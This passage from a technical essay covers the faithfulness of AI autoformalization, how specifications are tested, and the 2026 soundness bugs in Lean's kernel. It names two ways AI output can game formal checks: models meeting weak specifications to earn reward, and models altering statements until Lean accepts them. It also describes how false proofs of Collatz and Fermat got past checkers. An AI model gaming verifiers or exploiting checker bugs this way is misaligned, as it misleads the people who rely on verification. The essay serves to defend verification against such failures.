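Only the last requirement forces the program to return [1, 3, 3]. A verifier would accept a correct sorting program under any of the four, so a successful proof doesn't reveal that a specification is too weak. A model rewarded for verified code could earn the reward with a program that meets a weak specification but doesn't sort correctly.

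### How often formalizations are wrong

Mohammad and Sheikh ran a pilot study on 400 randomly chosen outputs of a leading autoformalizer, a system that translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Nineteen percent of its formalizations in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, so there was no official version to compare with. An output was accepted if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. The most successful of the eight systems in the main comparison was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages. Its output compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements but was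 accepted for only 57.7 percent.

Three people who didn't know the judges' grades then examined all 67 translations that had compiled but failed. A majority confirmed that 54 were wrong and found the other 13 faithful, so real errors account for at least 23.8 points of the 29.5-point gap. An expert also reviewed 70 translations that both judges had accepted and agreed with the judges on 67 of them. Adding back the 13 faithful translations and removing about 3 in 70 of the accepted ones puts the agent's true success rate at roughly 61 percent.

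Much of the gap between the statements that compiled and those the judges accepted came from the error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's errors and try again, 203 compiled, but the judges accepted only 127. A model can remove an error by changing the statement until Lean accepts it, and the result may no longer be the theorem in the book. In the versions of the agent that could see errors, the judges accepted 82.9 percent of the results from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5 percent from runs of 19 to 24.

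Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent for each model, leaving gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 percentage points. These gaps could mean that the newer models still mistranslate about one statement in nine.

The rejected translations don't support that conclusion. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 and classified only four as translation errors. They attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and seven to one or both of these causes. One of the translation errors was in a theorem about how many different groups of size $n$ exist. The Lean version compared all the groups using the same built-in operation, so it counted them as one.

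The explanation is the same as for medical tests, where most positive results are false alarms if the disease is rare. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

Suppose that $m$ and $f$ are both 10 percent and that a judge grades 1,000 translations:

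| | 30% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Correct translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

A judge like this would accept only about 90 percent of a perfect translator's output. Translation errors caused most of the gap for the GPT-5.2 agent. The newer models had gaps of 11 to 13 points, mostly because the judge rejected correct translations, and real errors accounted for less than 2 of those points.

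The reviewers were models, and Opus was reviewing its own work. On translations that people had already labelled, the reviewers missed about one error in six. Nine cases don't depend on the reviewers, because GPT-5.2 gave different verdicts on two translations that Lean proved equivalent. At least one verdict in each pair was probably wrong. The newer models' true error rates remain unknown, since nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training.

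Results on harder material are much worse, though from weaker models. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system tested produced a compiling and apparently faithful version of 9.8 percent of the theorem statements. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6 percent. The tests covered specialised systems and open models, not the leading ones, and the model used as a judge agreed with human labels on only 75 percent of a sample of graduate-level statements. But a better judge wouldn't remove the difficulty with definitions. Before a theorem can be stated in Lean, somebody has to formalize the concepts it uses, and an error in one of these definitions affects every theorem that depends on it.

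### Statements that the context leaves open

Some statements are ambiguous out of context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook. An exercise mentions a vector space $V$ without specifying which numbers it uses, because an earlier page explains that they may be real or complex. A formalization in ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, covered only complex numbers. Other experts later judged it unfaithful and corrected it.

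Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called FaithAlign, which supplies the relevant context, and a companion set, FaithAlign-Gap, which leaves it out to test whether models answer "undecidable" when there is too little information to judge. They prepared three versions of each of 85 pairs of informal and Lean statements: one with context that makes the Lean statement faithful, one with context that makes it unfaithful, and one with no context, for which the right answer is "undecidable". GPT-6 Astra did best on the versions with no context, but it answered "undecidable" only 28.2 percent of the time. With context, it judged both of the other versions correctly in 96.9 percent of cases.

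So the model can apply either reading once someone supplies it. Otherwise, it usually picks one and gives a definite verdict without mentioning the other. This is a problem for any process that checks statements one at a time, as most automatic pipelines do.

Astra was also much better at deciding whether a formalization had a defect than at finding all of its defects. With full context, its overall verdicts were about 93 percent accurate, but it identified every defect in only about a third of the defective items. If an engineer repaired only the defects it reported, the formalization would often still be wrong.

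### Translating back

People who can't read Lean can check a formal statement by having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated formal versions of Texas laws back into English, but they then turned the back-translation into a second formula and used a solver to compare the two formulas.

Suppose a rule lets a driver pass on the right if the vehicle ahead is turning left ($L$) and the road is wide enough ($W$). The correct formula is $L \wedge W \rightarrow P$, where $P$ means that passing is allowed. If the model omits the width condition, it writes $L \rightarrow P$. An accurate translation back into English is "a driver may pass on the right if the vehicle ahead is turning left", and translating that sentence accurately gives $L \rightarrow P$ again. The two formulas are identical, so the check succeeds even though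 the formula allows passing on roads that are too narrow.

Only the first translation uses the original rule. If the other two are perfect, the formulas always agree, even when the first translation is wrong. A better back-translator therefore makes the solver's check less useful for detecting errors in the first translation. The check is still somewhat informative because rules that are confusing at one step tend to be confusing at the others, so disagreement is a sign of a difficult rule.

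The results fit this explanation. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Across all their experiments with repairs, the model flagged serious differences for about 16 percent of the rules that passed the solver's check and 29 percent of those that failed. One of the researchers, who read 25 formalizations without knowing the verdicts, found small errors in one of the 14 that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed, and no large errors. Most of the failures in this tiny sample were false alarms.

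When the formulas disagreed, the system located the faulty step, repaired it and tried again. For the traffic rules, with Claude used for every step, this raised the number that passed from 67 to 128 out of 150. But the number with a serious difference in the English comparison fell only from 18 to 15. The repairs mostly made the formulas consistent with each other, and had much less effect on whether they matched the law.

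Comparing the English directly would catch the missing road width, but it can miss errors that the translation into English leaves out. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, had models write formal assertions about Java code. One assertion required that, after a method inserted an element into a list, the list contain that element at the given position. A faulty version crashed if the element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. Its back-translation said that the element at the position "equals" the inserted one, which would also describe the correct version, so the model comparing the descriptions gave the faulty version a perfect score.

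Liu and colleagues therefore also run the assertions on generated inputs. If two plausible candidates remain, their tool finds an input on which they differ, here inserting null, and prompts the programmer to say what should happen. This handles ambiguity well because people find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula. Together, these steps raised a fairly small model's share of correct answers from 75 to 91.6 percent on one dataset. In the experiments, though, a program that knew the correct formalization answered in place of the programmer, whereas real programmers will sometimes be unsure or wrong.

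### Testing a specification

Programmers can test specifications on examples, just as they test programs. A specification should accept the right output for an input and reject wrong ones. Verification shows that the specification permits everything the program does ($T \subseteq \Phi$, in the notation of the earlier chain), but not that everything the specification permits is acceptable ($\Phi \subseteq W$).

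In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically generate wrong outputs that a Dafny program's specification should reject. They run the program on some inputs, record the outputs and have a language model replace each one with a plausible wrong output. Their example is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong output is 99.

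A specification that requires only a nonempty list and a result at least as large as every element rejects just one of the four results, 3. Requiring the result to be in the list also rules out 14 and 100. The specification still accepts 99 for the empty list until someone adds a rule for that case. All of these specifications pass Dafny's verifier.

These tests compare the specification with the program, not with the intended behaviour. If the program has a bug, its wrong outputs count as right, and a specification that describes the intended behaviour will fail verification. A person who writes the examples by hand avoids this problem but may overlook the same unusual cases as whoever wrote the specification. Huang and colleagues also point out that a perfect score may mean either that the specification is accurate or that the tests are too easy. Some specifications can't be run at all,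 for example if they refer to all whole numbers.

Mohammad and Sheikh apply a similar idea to mathematics. Their tool generates statements that should or shouldn't follow from a theorem and has Lean try to derive them from the formalization. They report that it caught 89.6 percent of altered formalizations while wrongly flagging 3 percent of faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge caught 63.3 percent, back-translation 58.9 percent, and a check for whether Lean could prove the formal statement 41.2 percent. But they created the errors with the same kinds of mechanical changes their tool looks for, which gave it an advantage.

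One of Mohammad and Sheikh's own examples formalizes the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The formalization used a monoid instead of a group, and the tool called it faithful. A group is a set with an operation in which every element has an inverse that undoes it, and a monoid drops the requirement of inverses. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention, but the theorem is false for monoids. One counterexample is a homomorphism from the whole numbers from 0 up, under addition, to the set {0, 1}, where combining two numbers means taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it isn't injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1.

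### Independent versions and human reviewers

If two translators work separately and produce equivalent statements, a slip by one of them is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove equivalence for 183 pairs of accepted formalizations. To rule out the trivial proofs that exist between any two theorems, they required each proof to use the statement it started from. They succeeded for 113 pairs. The other 70 were unresolved and may still be equivalent, because the automatic search stops after a limited effort.

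The paired translations came from versions of the same agent with different tools, so they were far from independent. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In the study with 227 statements, Gemini accepted 98.7 percent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If the original sentence leaves something unstated and both translators fill it in the same way, Lean will correctly prove their versions equivalent.

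Human review, the standard Zhang and colleagues used to measure their judges, is itself rather unreliable. On a random sample of 59 statements, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76 and 91 percent of the time. On the rejected translations, which were harder to judge, they agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time. In two of those cases, Lean confirmed errors that most of the reviewers had missed, including a missing condition that $a \le b$, without which the statement was false. Experts had also missed the ProofNet error. Reviewers do better when they can use Lean to test unusual cases, such as empty sets and matrices without inverses, than when they only read the statement.

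### Assumptions about the physical world

A specification for a machine has to match the physical world as well as someone's intentions. To prove that a drone never comes within five metres of a person, engineers need a mathematical description of drones, people and wind, and no prover can establish that the description is right.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to guaranteed safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, largely on these grounds. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that the models behind them will be simplified and uncertain. Engineers formally verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. He expects the problem to be worse for the threats that matter most. He thinks that proving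 a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body in detail and measuring its initial state. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would need some way to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. This is the inclusion rule applied to the world instead of the program. For the virus, the paper suggests checking whether any of its proteins could let it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene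 therapies.

They add that engineers can monitor a system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if measurements no longer match the model. A proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of failure, so they don't promise that nothing will ever fail. They propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine. They also argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, but that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to inspect.

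The reply shows that Dickson demands more precision than a safety proof needs. His main point still stands, because the soundness of an overapproximation is itself a claim about the world, which only experiments and expert judgement can support. The virus test is valid only if surface proteins are the only way in and the chemistry calculations never miss a match. People also can't write down an assumption they don't know they are making. Before row-hammer attacks, hardly anyone would have listed "memory cells change only when something writes to them" as an assumption. A monitor can catch some of these surprises, provided it measures the right thing and the backup has time to act.

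The proponents recommend the method for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. But they also want to use it on AI systems that may be able to manipulate human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of that. The post's nearest answer is to accept a solution from such a system only with a proof that it is the one correct solution, so that the system can only give that solution or withhold it. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would meet that condition. It is probably small, since most useful requests, including nearly all requests for a program, have many acceptable answers.

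## Errors in the proof checker and the code it trusts

Even when a formal statement is right, the result is reliable only if the checker rejects every invalid proof. Accepting a single invalid proof can make every statement provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. People who hunt for soundness bugs therefore try to make a proof assistant accept a proof of "False", a statement that by definition has no proof.

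### From text to proof term

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts:

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

An expression like this is a proof term. To check it, the kernel works out the type of each part. Here `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A, so the result proves "B and A", as required. If the author had forgotten the swap, the result would have the type "A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

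People seldom write proof terms by hand. They write instructions such as "simplify" or "use induction", and a large program called the elaborator follows them to construct the term. Users can change almost anything about the elaborator. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* explains that a Lean file can redefine what the word "theorem" does and run code that writes to the disk. None of this should affect soundness, because the kernel checks the finished term from scratch.

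The kernel still has two complicated jobs. It has to decide whether two expressions are equal, often by computing them, as with $2+2$ and $4$. It also has to process inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to construct it. For example, a whole number is either zero or the successor of another whole number. The kernel generates the rule for proof by induction from this definition, and a mistake in a generated rule is as harmful as a false axiom.

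Dafny relies on its solver's answer and produces no proof term for a second program to check. A mistake in the solver or in the translation into formulas can therefore make Dafny report a wrong program as verified.

### The bugs of 2026

For many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that this changed when AI models became good at finding them. Earlier in 2026, Tristan Stérin used AI to search proof assistants for bugs and found seven proofs of False in Rocq, three in other Lean checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel. A soundness bug was found in the official kernel in July.

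Whether each of the July bugs mattered depends on how people check proofs. A Lean file can run its own code in the same process as the kernel, where it may be able to tamper with the kernel's memory. For proofs from an author who might cheat, Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user writes the statement without a proof in a challenge file and lists the permitted axioms in a settings file. Comparator processes the author's solution in a sandbox and exports the resulting terms as plain data that cannot run code. It then checks that the solution's statement matches the challenge and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and gives the terms to the kernel.

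The first fix came on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for free variables, meaning names that nothing has introduced, but it did not check "opaque" definitions, whose contents other proofs may not use. Exploiting the bug required running code in the same process, which already allowed cruder attacks. The bug did not affect Comparator.

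Version 4.32.2 followed on July 28 and fixed the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" described below. By August 10, when version 4.33.0 came out, the developers had identified five definite soundness bugs, including those two. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), in the same reference manual, lists two of the five that could get past Comparator if nobody ran a second checker: the Collatz bug and a failure to recognise that certain types might be propositions. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI submitted several of the bug reports, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity.

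More followed on August 21. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a bug in how the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal. The kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete, so it may fail to detect that two expressions are equal. It can therefore confirm that $a$ equals $b$ and that $b$ equals $c$, but fail to confirm directly that $a$ equals $c$. The record added this third equality automatically, so the result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons. Each equality was harmless in itself, but the kernel compared the same expressions at two stages of generating an induction rule. If the results differed, the two parts of the rule no longer matched, which was enough to derive False. The repaired kernel records only the pairs it has compared.

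Another bug was in a function that checks whether something is a proposition. When the function couldn't determine this, it returned false, and the kernel skipped a restriction that applies only to propositions. That case now produces an error. The developers had to fix this twice because another file contained a copy of the faulty code.

Two further problems were in code that the kernel depends on, so they would have affected even a kernel with no bugs of its own. Lean counts how many places use each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, and nothing stopped it from overflowing, so Lean could free memory that was still in use. On a computer with enough memory, an attacker could have used this to prove False with a malicious file. The other problem was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large integers. Older versions give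 wrong answers in rare cases, and some official Lean releases included one of these versions.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a counterexample.

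On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar had found a kernel bug and was cheekily using it in the launch of his company. The company's technology includes Candle, a checker with its own correctness proof, which Kumar co-wrote. He had a commercial reason to publicize a flaw in Lean, but that doesn't affect whether the bug was real.

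The faulty code dealt with nested inductive types. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of a tree refers to lists of trees. The kernel handles this by creating a temporary version of the list type for trees. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces the bug to types that take an argument none of their data uses. This argument disappeared from the temporary version, and the kernel checked only that version. An invalid expression in that argument therefore went unchecked and could make the kernel accept a proof of False.

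The elaborator does check these arguments, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. The "disproof" ran code that sent its definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions that Lean restrict such code misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly. He is right that the kernel must not depend on the elaborator, since the kernel is supposed to reject false proofs even when the elaborator is wrong.

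Kumar had also run the proof through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda accepted the proof too, because of an unrelated bug. It checked the argument that the official kernel ignored, but it didn't verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted one part of the structure. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but Kumar used a version without the fix.

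Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner thinks several people found such bugs at about the same time because models capable of finding them had only just become available.

Readers of the disproof soon realised that it relied on a bug in the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the Lean team published a fix one hour later. The kernel now checks the arguments before they disappear. A later change also requires them to follow the rules for a type's parameters, which is stricter than requiring them to be valid expressions.

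Comparator alone would not have helped. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug survives export and advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The Lean team then made nanoda a default part of Comparator's public website and began tracking its updates daily.

### A string with two meanings

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published another "proof", this time of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Its article, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, includes a screenshot of Lean apparently accepting the proof. The company found the underlying problem while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

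A Lean function has a logical definition, which proofs use, and usually also a compiled version, which runs much faster. The two should agree, but they didn't for a function that extracts part of a string. When the requested position was far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gave an empty string, whereas the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem can be derived from that contradiction.

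The kernel worked correctly. It uses only logical definitions and never derived the second answer. That answer came from `native_decide`, a proof command that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. The command that lists a theorem's axioms showed the three standard ones plus a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. Anyone who read the list, or ran Comparator permitting only the standard axioms, would have rejected the proof.

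The Lean team merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report. Five days later, another change made the compiled function agree with its definition.

A semantic gap like this one matters more for verified software than for mathematics. Suppose someone proves a theorem about a Lean program that uses the string function, then compiles the program and runs it. The proof relies on the function's logical definition, but the running program relies on its compiled code. The proof's list of axioms can look ordinary and contain no extra axiom that would reveal the difference. De Moura's converted zlib library also depends on Lean's compiler when it runs, even though the kernel has checked the theorem about it.

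### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for a second checker is about probability. Suppose that two checkers each miss 1 percent of false proofs, independently of each other. The chance that both miss the same one is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01 percent. Without independence, the second factor has to be the share of the first checker's misses that the second one also misses. If that is 10 percent, the pair misses 0.1 percent of false proofs, ten times as many.

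Shared code makes independence unlikely. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, handles inductive types with code that he ported from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too. Programmers can also make the same mistake separately when they implement the same difficult rule. The official kernel's failures in 2026 show how much protection nanoda gave:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Release with the fix | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
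|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (Collatz) | July 28 | Yes, in a version that lacked a recent fix |
| Further bugs that OpenAI reported in July | August 10 | No |
| Equality that depended on earlier questions | August 21 | No |
| Overflowing reference count | August 21 | No |
| Failure to recognise a proposition | August 21 | Yes |

Nanoda therefore stopped most of these false proofs, but far fewer than 99 percent. The sample is small, and it is biased because people and AI systems were looking for bugs.

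Probabilities are also the wrong way to assess the risk when an author is trying to deceive the checkers. Even someone who submits false proofs at random, each with a 0.01 percent chance of passing, has about a 63 percent chance ($1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$) of getting at least one through in 10,000 attempts. An author who has studied both checkers may need only one attempt, if both have bugs that let the same false proof through.

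Even when two checkers each have a bug, a false proof passes both only if the same invalid step gets past both. If the proof uses the first checker's bug in one place and the second's in another, each checker rejects the step that relies on the other's bug. In the Collatz case, one step got past both because the official kernel didn't inspect the argument at all, which left the author free to choose an expression that nanoda would accept. Each additional checker with different code makes such a combination of bugs harder to find.

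Lean's community runs the Kernel Arena, a public collection of valid and invalid proofs that helps developers test their checkers. The Arena currently includes 36 checkers. For the bug in remembered equalities, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that current versions of nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel reject the false proof, while two lesser-known checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accept it. The 36 checkers are probably not all independent, since some have names like still-nanoda and sokonanoda.

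The Arena also records nanoda's past failures. In Lean's *Test "level-imax-leq"*, nanoda ignored an added 1 when it compared the levels of two types, and so accepted a comparison that amounted to $1 \le 0$. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* covers a simpler mistake. A checker should generate the induction rules itself and compare them with the rules in the exported file, but nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched.

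### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks storing proofs for other programs to check is a mistake. In *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026), he recommends a design that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s for the LCF system. In that design, a theorem is a value that the programming language lets only the kernel create. Each rule of logic is a function that takes existing theorems and returns a new one. A theorem can therefore exist only if the kernel checked every step, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof.

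Two days after the Collatz fix, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer, and that doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. He also admitted that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

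Two days later, De Moura's account of the OpenAI reports gave several examples of bugs that nanoda caught. These examples don't quite contradict Paulson, because the researchers had found the bugs by searching for them, and nobody learned of one from nanoda rejecting a proof. But a second checker is useful if it stops a false proof, even if the bug is already known.

Paulson also complains that systems with stored proofs put too much into the kernel, and the Collatz bug supports his view. Isabelle constructs inductive types from simpler principles outside its kernel, so an error in that construction makes a proof fail instead of creating a false theorem. Lean has since moved a little in this direction. In August, Breitner announced `lean-inductive-models`, a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the resulting rules hold. It caught both exploits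 that an OpenAI agent had produced for the bug in remembered equalities.

For proofs by untrusted authors, though, stored proofs have an advantage that Paulson's comparison omits. A proof term is data, so anyone can copy it to another computer and check it there without running the author's code. Without a stored proof, repeating the check requires rerunning that code, and the kernel is safe only as long as the code cannot bypass the programming language's protections.

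### Checkers with their own proofs

Developers can also prove that a checker never accepts a false proof. Candle, the system Kumar worked on, is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light. It builds on CakeML, the verified compiler mentioned earlier, so the guarantee can extend from the rules of logic down to machine code. But HOL Light's logic is much simpler than Lean's, and Candle can't check Lean proofs.

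Carneiro has been working for several years on a similar proof for lean4lean, and he reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug. At the time of the Collatz case, his proof didn't yet cover inductive types, which is why the copied bug was still there. De Moura says Carneiro would have found it when he reached that part. By December 2026 there were rumours that an AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

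On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step in set theory, a simpler and better understood system. This was translation validation applied to a proof checker. After a few weeks, the modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

He then turned to a fully verified checker, con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under his close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, with types as sets and terms as their members. False is interpreted as the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. With eight threads, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

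This result has two conditions. The first is that the set theory must be consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so any such proof needs an assumption from outside the system. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that the two systems also agree on every statement of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Many set theorists regard these cardinals as a modest assumption, and finding a contradiction there would be a much bigger discovery than finding a bug in Lean.

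The other condition is that con-leche runs correctly. It depends on Lean's compiler, memory management and large-number arithmetic, the same kinds of code that caused trouble in August. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. If both checkers accept a proof, a compiler fault is unlikely to be the reason, because both compilers would need faults with the same effect. The refinement proof relies on Aeneas translating the Rust code faithfully.

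The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which also introduces some circularity. In principle, an undiscovered bug in that kernel could have let a false correctness proof through. Even then, con-leche would accept something false only if it had a bug of its own, and other checkers can also examine its correctness proof.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four along with the official kernel and a variant that stops if it detects memory corruption.

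### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He released the AI-written proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read before judging it.

Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out four questions to ask about such a proof, in response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. According to the post, in many of these cases nobody had yet done the necessary tests systematically. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians and programmers ran the tests within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on November 21.

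The first test was whether the formal statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers, and it states that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

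The exception for $s = 1$ comes from a Lean convention like the one for matrix inverses. The zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

The second test was whether the library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

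The third test is whether the library proves that particular statement. For this, the community wrote a short file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison feature in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't use `native_decide`.

The last test was whether the proof was valid. Nanoda accepted the export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean4lean accepted every module, though five passed only after Sutherland raised the default limit on the number of steps. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the inductive types in the proof, but a newer version of con-leche supported it. By the next day, the official kernel,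 con-ron and several other independent checkers had also accepted the proof.

Claude wrote con-leche and also helped Sutherland run his checks, so it is useful that nanoda and the official kernel have different origins. The Collatz "disproof" had to get a single invalid expression past two checkers, one of them out of date. A similar trick here would have had to work on all of these checkers, including two with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

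Trusting Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also requires only that Lean's logic is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than many theorems need. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could confirm a counterexample, and Lean could then prove the hypothesis false, contradicting Alpöge's proof.

These checks required a lot of computing. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends roughly 100 gigabytes of memory for repeating the full comparison. Another Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current method for external checkers does not scale to projects this large. His team is working on a more compact export format and on letting external checkers work incrementally.

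## Verified systems that turned out to be wrong

A verified program runs alongside unverified code, on a runtime and an operating system that its proof assumes are correct. The verification boundary separates code covered by checked proofs from code trusted without them. Researchers have tested a few verified systems thoroughly enough to show where their bugs lie relative to this boundary.

### CompCert under random testing

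Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. This works only if the C standard allows each program exactly one output, so Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the standard and must not depend on any of the 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler.

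"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including the partly verified CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One function compiled with CompCert checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a truth value, which is either 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program returned false. Treating both numbers as unsigned would give that result, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which prepared the program for the verified part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover these conversions between number types.

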